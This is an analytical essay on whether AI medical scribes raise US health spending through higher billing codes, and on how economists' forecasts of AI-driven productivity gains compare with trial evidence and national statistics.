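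If a million American doctors each billed $3,000 to $6,000 more a year, health spending would rise by $3 billion to $6 billion, or about 0.1 percent. On this evidence, scribes add to spending, but too little to be a major cause of high American health costs.

Companies that sell scribes advertise larger gains. PHTI cites a health system that earned $1,004 more per provider per month after it adopted a scribe, about four times UCSF's figure, but the number comes from a report on customers of the scribe company Suki. Another company claims a gain of $13,000 per clinician a year. These companies have a strong incentive to publicise their best results, as EHR companies did when they promised doctors higher billing.

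The companies originally sold scribes as a way to save doctors time. *Policy brief*, a paper on what it calls the coding arms race, says they now emphasise revenue. One reason is competition. The doctors' network Doximity offers a free scribe, so a company that charges for one has to do more than write down the conversation, and better-paid billing codes are an obvious selling point.

### Whether the higher codes are justified

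Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed under the two highest codes rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

Much of this probably had nothing to do with scribes, because the period includes the 2021 change in billing rules and most hospitals adopted scribes only near its end. Trilliant had no comparison group, but its earlier research can serve as a rough one. In physicians' offices generally, the share of visits billed under the second-highest code for returning patients rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023, an increase of 6.5 percentage points, which is close to the bottom of the range for the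 six systems.

Trilliant thinks the likely cause is better documentation, because doctors used to leave out details that would have supported a higher code. It argues that fraud would require a conspiracy among unrelated organisations, and that a recording of each visit makes false codes easy to detect. The conspiracy argument is reasonable, but upcoding can happen without one if the software suggests extra codes and busy doctors accept them. Recordings help detect false codes only if someone keeps them, and GAO notes that some products may not store recordings or transcripts.

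Insurers draw the opposite conclusion. Their most-quoted figure, $2.3 billion in extra spending, comes from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that works with the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. The Association's members are insurers, who would like to pay hospitals less. The Association estimates that $663 million of hospital inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that the estimate covers about three years, so it comes to less than $0.8 billion a year.

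*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports the inpatient part of the research, which used insurance claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to measure the share of hospital stays with a code for a complication or second illness. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, that share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent.

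They then looked for cases where coding changed without a matching change in treatment. In one group of hospitals, the share of maternity stays coded with anaemia from blood loss rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where this diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of stays. It found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases it reviewed met the clinical criteria.

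The audit is good evidence of upcoding at that hospital system, which was one of the most extreme in the country. The wider data are more ambiguous. The hospitals where anaemia codes grew fastest had started at about half the rate of the others (4.0 against 7.9 percent), so they may have been missing real cases. Doctors can also treat milder anaemia with iron, which the study did not count. But catching up can't explain why these hospitals ended well above the others.

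The study's link to AI is its weakest part. As DHInsights points out, the study does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as the period before much AI adoption. Yet more than half of the total increase in the share of complex stays at the fast-growing hospitals had already happened by the last quarter of 2023, when the share was 54.2 percent. Something else must have started the rise, though AI may have helped it continue.

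Hospitals say that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changed coding rules and easier cases being treated outside hospital. It also accuses insurers of exaggerating illness themselves, citing MedPAC's estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to ordinary Medicare. These are fair points, and $40 billion is far more than anyone has attributed to AI coding in hospitals. But ageing can't explain why one hospital system diagnosed anaemia in eight times as many mothers within two years.

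In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association put the cost of AI-backed billing tools at about $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The companies that make the tools replied that the billing system is the problem. Insurers, hospitals and technology companies at a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) agreed that AI was raising billing levels, but PHTI's director said there was no good data for 2025 yet (Axios, 2026, *Future of Health Care*).

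A University of Minnesota study may provide better data. According to McDill (2026), the researchers plan to use national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health system adopts a scribe. They will separate the effect of more visits from the effect of higher codes, which should show whether UCSF's result holds elsewhere. They planned to finish in December 2026. Claims alone won't show whether the higher codes are accurate, because that requires checking what happened in the visit.

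### How insurers have responded

Some insurers now use software that automatically lowers the billing code on a claim when it looks too high. Others compare doctors with colleagues who treat similar patients, or pay less for certain extras. The AHA objects that insurers often do this without reading the medical record, so the provider has to appeal to get paid. PHTI reports that several insurers have paused or dropped such policies after opposition, and that legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict them. Nobody knows yet how much the cuts have saved.

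Payment cuts that apply to all doctors also reduce the income of those who never used an AI scribe, many of whom work in small or rural practices. These doctors did not cause the increase in billing, and the easiest way for them to recover the lost income is to buy a scribe.

The same escalation has appeared in prior authorisation, where an insurer has to approve a treatment before it will pay. Sahni and colleagues listed this among the main sources of savings for private insurers. Each submission costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. AI can write the request for the provider and assess it for the insurer, which should lower both costs. But PHTI found no evidence of savings for the system as a whole, and several participants in its workshop described automated exchanges that multiplied the messages per request. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions," one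 provider said. If AI halves the cost of a submission but doubles the number of submissions, the total cost stays the same.

PHTI's participants generally favoured lowering the prices of medical services to offset the higher billing codes. PHTI's director makes a similar argument in *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?* (Pearson, 2026). If AI makes care cheaper to deliver, providers will keep the savings unless insurers negotiate lower rates. Software companies can also take the savings. In Pearson's example, a tool saves a hospital $10 million in labour but costs $12 million.

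### Savings beyond scribes

The closest thing to a measured saving is in medical coding, the work of turning notes into bills. GAO cites a developer's claim that its software cut yearly coding costs by more than $1 million in the emergency departments of a five-hospital system. The claim is plausible because the software could let the hospitals pay fewer coders, but it comes from the company that sells the software and does not show whether the bills went up.

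Some new prior authorisation systems are a promising exception. They check the insurer's rules during the visit, so the doctor can add missing information before sending the request. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, the insurer's affiliate Optum Rx reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information. These results are self-reported and cover a narrow set of drug requests, but the design removes work for both doctors and insurers instead of speeding up their disputes.

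Breast screening provides better evidence that AI can save labour. In a Swedish randomised trial with about 80,000 women, software sorted the x-rays by risk, and radiologists needed 44 percent fewer readings without finding fewer cancers. Two radiologists normally read each x-ray in Sweden, so the software could replace many of the second readings. American clinics usually use only one radiologist per x-ray, so they have much less labour to save.

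AI advice on treatment could raise costs. In a comparison on 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' plans (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Some of the extra tests might have found something important, and a hospital could instruct a model to consider costs. Still, a model that suggests every reasonable test will not save money by default, especially where providers earn a fee for each test.

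Many cost-effectiveness studies of AI may overestimate the benefits because they omit infrastructure and other indirect costs, according to a 2025 review cited by Pearson. Medicare is now testing the use of AI in prior authorisation for a few services that patients often don't need. It is also testing whether health technology companies can lower medical costs while improving care, Axios reported in July 2026.

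### A faster payoff than EHRs

In *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* (2023), Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at UCSF, and Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, expected generative AI to benefit health care with less delay than earlier technologies. They accepted that new technologies often disappoint for years and that medicine is a particularly hard place to introduce them, but argued that generative AI improves quickly and that hospitals are better prepared to change their workflow, staffing and culture than they were for EHRs.

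Forecasts of rapid AI adoption have been right about documentation tools. In a recent survey of large health systems that PHTI cites, every system had adopted them. UCSF's doctors saw slightly more patients after they got an AI scribe, which removes typing, whereas many doctors lost time when they got an EHR, which added it. Scribes have improved a great deal since April 2025, when UCSF's data end, so current ones may save more time.

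There is less evidence of the other changes Wachter and Brynjolfsson expected. Most AI scribes are used in the same visits, with the same staff and billing codes. A better model could draft a more accurate note, but it could also find more diagnoses to bill. Wachter and Brynjolfsson's argument was about productivity and quality, so modest gains in both would confirm it even if spending did not fall, whereas Sahni and colleagues' forecast requires spending to fall.

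Paying providers a fixed amount per patient would remove the reward for higher visit codes, but other reasons to code more would remain. Medicare Advantage, for example, pays a plan more for members with more recorded illnesses. Even Kaiser, which keeps what it saves, recently agreed to pay $556 million to resolve allegations of fraudulent coding, according to Trilliant.

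## Economy-wide AI productivity forecasts and the same errors

Economists using nearly the same formula have forecast that AI will raise American productivity by anywhere from 0.7 percent to about 20 percent over ten years. The formula resembles RAND's and has several of the same weaknesses. National statistics so far show a small effect at most. But much of the best field evidence comes from older AI systems, and AI differs from EHRs in ways that could make the low forecasts too low.

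### One formula, very different answers

RAND multiplied a percentage saved by the base cost and by the rise in adoption. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, did much the same for the whole economy. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the general form of such forecasts:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × saving per task

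Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital, by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. He assumed that AI could do 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that businesses would find 23 percent of those worth automating within the ten years. He also assumed that automation would save 27 percent of the labour in each of those tasks, and that labour made up 57 percent of costs. Multiplying these four figures gives the 0.7 percent.

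Some of these inputs rest on as little evidence as RAND's. The 27 percent is the average result of two experiments, one on writing tasks and one in customer support. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision (software that interprets images), and Acemoglu applied it to AI in general.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reached a much higher figure. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks took 80 percent less time on average. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, condenses the rest of the calculation. People regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and did them five times faster, so the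 productivity gain is 0.11 × ln(5), or about 18 percent over ten years.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 4.6% (19.9% × 23%) | About 11% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 80%, entered as ln(5) = 161% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | About 11% |

The second forecast is about 15 times the first. The larger share of tasks accounts for a factor of 2.4, and the larger gain per task for a factor of six. The evidence explains only a factor of three in the gain per task, since 80 percent is about three times 27 percent. The other factor of two comes from the logarithm.

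If people save 80 percent of the time on 11 percent of their work, they free about 9 percent of their hours. The logarithm gives a gain of 18 percent, on the assumption that people then do five times as many of the faster tasks, so that those tasks take up as much of the day as before. That gain may be right for a programmer with a long list of features to build, but it is less likely for an office that writes five times as many memos, because the extra memos may be worth little.

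Anthropic (2026) tested this assumption in a later report. In the original forecast, AI adds 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per hour). If the tasks within a job depend more on each other, so that a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them, the figure falls to between 0.7 and 0.9. If workers can easily switch to whatever AI speeds up most, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6. The measured inputs are the same in all of these results. RAND's simulation varied the percentages saved but not the formula, so it could not have shown this uncertainty.

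According to BMO, a Canadian bank, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth and raise output by 1 percent by 2036. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) builds on Acemoglu's method but counts a wider range of occupations as affected.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives the highest forecast, about 20 percent over ten years. It keeps Acemoglu's 19.9 and 57 percent, drops his 23 percent, and replaces the saving per task with a projected productivity boost of 175.1 percent, which assumes that models keep improving. But the formula requires a saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time per task. With 64 percent in the formula, the total falls to about 7 percent (or 11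 percent with Anthropic's logarithm). Restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent as well lowers the 7 percent to 1.7 percent.

### Chosen tasks and unchecked answers

RAND took several of its estimates of transcription savings from companies that sold EHRs. Anthropic also sells the product it evaluated, although it published its method and a long list of limitations. A more serious problem is that people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and the forecast applies the savings on those tasks to all work of the same type. METR gives translation as an example. Claude may well translate a given paragraph five times faster than a person, but the official category for translation also covers legal documents and scientific texts, which a translator might not give to Claude.

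Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10 percent higher success rate than newer users. Some of them presumably learned to use it better, but people who got poor results early may also have stopped using it, which would leave the more successful users in the long-term group.

Most of the controlled trials Anthropic cites for comparison found savings of 14 to 56 percent, and one found a loss. With a saving of 40 percent instead of 80, Anthropic's formula gives about 0.6 points a year instead of 1.8. Many of those trials used older models, so 40 percent may be too low for current ones.

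The 80 percent figure also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. RAND similarly counted the typist's wages but only three months of the doctor's extra time. In its later report, Anthropic multiplied the savings by the share of tasks that Claude completed successfully. That lowered the forecast from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year, or to 1.0 using data from businesses that build Claude into their own software.

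Even this correction is probably too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, and that the AI's answer is unusable one time in three. The user spends 12 minutes on every attempt and another hour on each failure, an average of 32 minutes. If checking each answer takes another ten minutes, the average rises to 42 minutes. The saving is then 30 percent, compared with 80 percent if every answer were usable and needed no checking. Checking time matters a great deal once the AI is fast.

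### Felt speed and measured speed

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The trial was small, and its developers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. It gives little evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar programs. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is more worrying for forecasters, because many estimates of AI's benefits depend on asking people how much time they save.

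METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part again, and their tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers the reduction was 4 percent, and that confidence interval also includes zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some of the most enthusiastic did not take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The trial lost many successful users, the group that supplied a disproportionate share of RAND's evidence.

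METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as *valuable*, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR e-mailed responded, and keen AI users were probably more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It could examine the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

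### What the saved time is worth

Speed and value differ partly because people change what they do. METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code, with each item taking an hour. AI then halves the time for code. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. But the engineer still spends four hours on each and produces four documents and eight pieces of code. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra four pieces of code were not worth writing when each took an hour.

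The range gets much wider as the speedup from AI grows. In METR's example, if coding becomes five times faster, the gain is 67 percent by the first measure, 200 percent by the second, and 124 percent in value. Conversations with Claude record the tasks people choose now that they have AI, so the savings in them can be real and still overstate what people gain.

RAND's forecast had a similar problem, because the hospital could not turn saved nursing time into a smaller payroll. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The surveys, conducted in late 2023 and in 2024, covered 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Neither earnings nor recorded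 hours changed noticeably in any of the occupations, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

The study is better evidence on pay and hours than on output. A worker who saves an hour a week and uses it to serve more customers produces more, even if her pay and hours stay the same. The study covers early chatbots, and current systems can do much more. Humlum told Fortune that much real work takes more than typing a request into a chatbot. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume people use all the time they save productively.

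Who gets the savings matters less for AI than it did for EHRs. A doctor paid for the EHR software, but the insurer kept the $40 saved when a blood test was cancelled. A company that buys AI for its own staff also pays their wages, so it can keep what it saves. The workers may see little of the savings, which gives them less reason to tell their manager that a job now takes half as long.

The formula also ignores how competitors respond. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write twice as many filings, each becomes more productive, but the dispute may take just as long to settle. Sahni and colleagues left marketing out of their health care forecast for this reason. Anthropic included it, and market researchers and marketing specialists account for about 5 percent of the total gain in Anthropic's forecast. Removing them would lower that gain from 1.8 points to about 1.7, so this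 error looks small unless many other occupations have the same problem.

### What national figures show

CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that American labour productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Brynjolfsson, the economist who described the J-curve, estimated growth of 2.7 percent for 2025 and took it as evidence that AI was starting to pay off. Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* quotes him as arguing that output stayed strong while revised figures showed far fewer jobs than first reported.

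Most other economists who have examined the data give AI less credit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, find that the pickup probably reflects factors at work before generative AI spread. They add that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The Kansas City Fed found that industries with more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the national change. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds no strong evidence yet of a lasting acceleration, but notes that the signals were just as mixed early in the productivity surge of the 1990s.

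Fortune (2026) cites St. Louis Fed research that attributes a 1.1 percent rise in productivity between 2022 and late 2024 to generative AI, and calls the rise modest. But this is equivalent to about 0.6 percent in TFP, so if the estimate is right, AI achieved in two years nearly what Acemoglu forecast for ten. The estimate, however, is based on workers' own reports of the hours they saved and assumes that those hours became output, an assumption the Danish data cast doubt on.

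Spending on AI also raises GDP, whether or not AI saves anyone any time. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates this effect using the Federal Reserve's economic model. Data centres and their equipment now cost roughly $840 billion a year, but the United States imports most of the equipment, so the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the figure to 0.6 percent. Counting this increase as a productivity gain would be like counting a hospital's purchase of an EHR as a saving. Furman believes AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

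We can't yet tell from the national figures which forecast is right. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in a series that has just moved by a full point for disputed reasons. Anthropic's 1.8 points would eventually be easy to see, but that forecast assumes every business adopts AI over ten years, and businesses are only a few years into that period.

### How AI differs from an EHR

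AI has improved quickly since most of these measurements. The developers in METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, and the Danish surveys are older still. Anthropic's forecast assumes that Claude will remain at its 2025 level for ten years, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. EHR software improved too, but doctors in 2019 still used it for broadly the same things as in 2005.

Acemoglu's forecast uses fixed percentages, so it leaves out the effects of improvements in AI. In the experiments behind *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by about 8 percent. In Acemoglu's formula, five years of that progress would raise the saving from 27 to about 52 percent and the total productivity gain from 0.7 to 1.4 percent. If better and cheaper models also made it worthwhile to automate all of the tasks AI can do, instead of 23 percent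 of them, the total would reach 5.9 percent. It would be higher still if AI could do more than 19.9 percent of tasks, and that share is hard to defend as a limit for the next ten years.

AI agents can also complete whole tasks, whereas an EHR always needed someone to type into it. METR reports that coding agents can now finish some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes made between April 2025 and June 2026 to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models supplied those time estimates, and contributors might never have attempted some of the work by hand, but faster typing alone could not explain that much output in a day.

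If an agent works alone for three hours, the person spends time only on giving the instructions and checking the result. The time saved then depends largely on how long checking takes. Checking is quick where a computer can test the result, as with much software, but slow for a legal opinion or a diagnosis.

Businesses and consumers have adopted AI without a subsidy comparable to the $36 billion that the government paid doctors and hospitals to use EHRs. Carollo and colleagues report rapid growth among both. The median worker in METR's survey would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because Claude estimated the salaries and because employers, not the workers surveyed, get the value of the tools. People who freely choose a tool probably benefit from it, but the benefit could be less tedious work rather than more output.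 Doctors with an AI scribe, for example, felt relief even though it saved them no measurable time.

AI might also help with the complementary changes that EHRs lacked. Walker and colleagues put the price of each hospital interface at $50,000, and an agent that writes software could make such connections much cheaper. It could also help train staff or identify where work is delayed. But Acemoglu, quoted in Fortune, lists "organizational adjustment" first among the things productivity gains require, and an agent can't make two departments agree on who does what. Researchers have yet to measure how much AI speeds up such changes.

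The formula also counts only the work that people already do, so it leaves out gains from new discoveries, such as a better battery that AI helps scientists find. Carollo and colleagues think AI already seems to be speeding up research. They find little effect on productivity so far but expect a large one in the long run.

### One failure is not a base rate

RAND's forecast is a single case, so it can't show the base rate, which is how often something happens across a whole class of cases. People still discuss it because it went wrong. Forecasts that turn out about right attract little attention, so a collection of famous technology forecasts will have a higher share of failures than technology forecasts as a whole.

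People who expect large gains often choose their examples in the opposite way. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Chad Syverson calls AI plausibly the newest general purpose technology, after electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer, and notes that the earlier ones brought faster productivity growth (EIG, 2026). They did, but economists tend to call a technology general purpose after it has transformed the economy. The computer also belongs on the lists of both successes and disappointments, since it raised national productivity growth in the late 1990s and was the technology behind the EHR.

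*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 percent a year and never exceeded 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a total fall of about a quarter, while the actual fall was about four-fifths.

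*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a list of 100 innovations that two futurists in 1967 had called very likely. Experts judged that fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but that about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

Neither study measured savings inside organisations, so these results can't establish that forecasters tend to overestimate those savings while underestimating how fast a technology will improve. That pattern would fit both solar power and EHRs, and it would mean AI's capabilities could beat expectations while the savings disappoint. Finding a base rate for forecasts like RAND's would require a large set of savings estimates, collected without regard to how they turned out and each compared with what providers or firms later spent.
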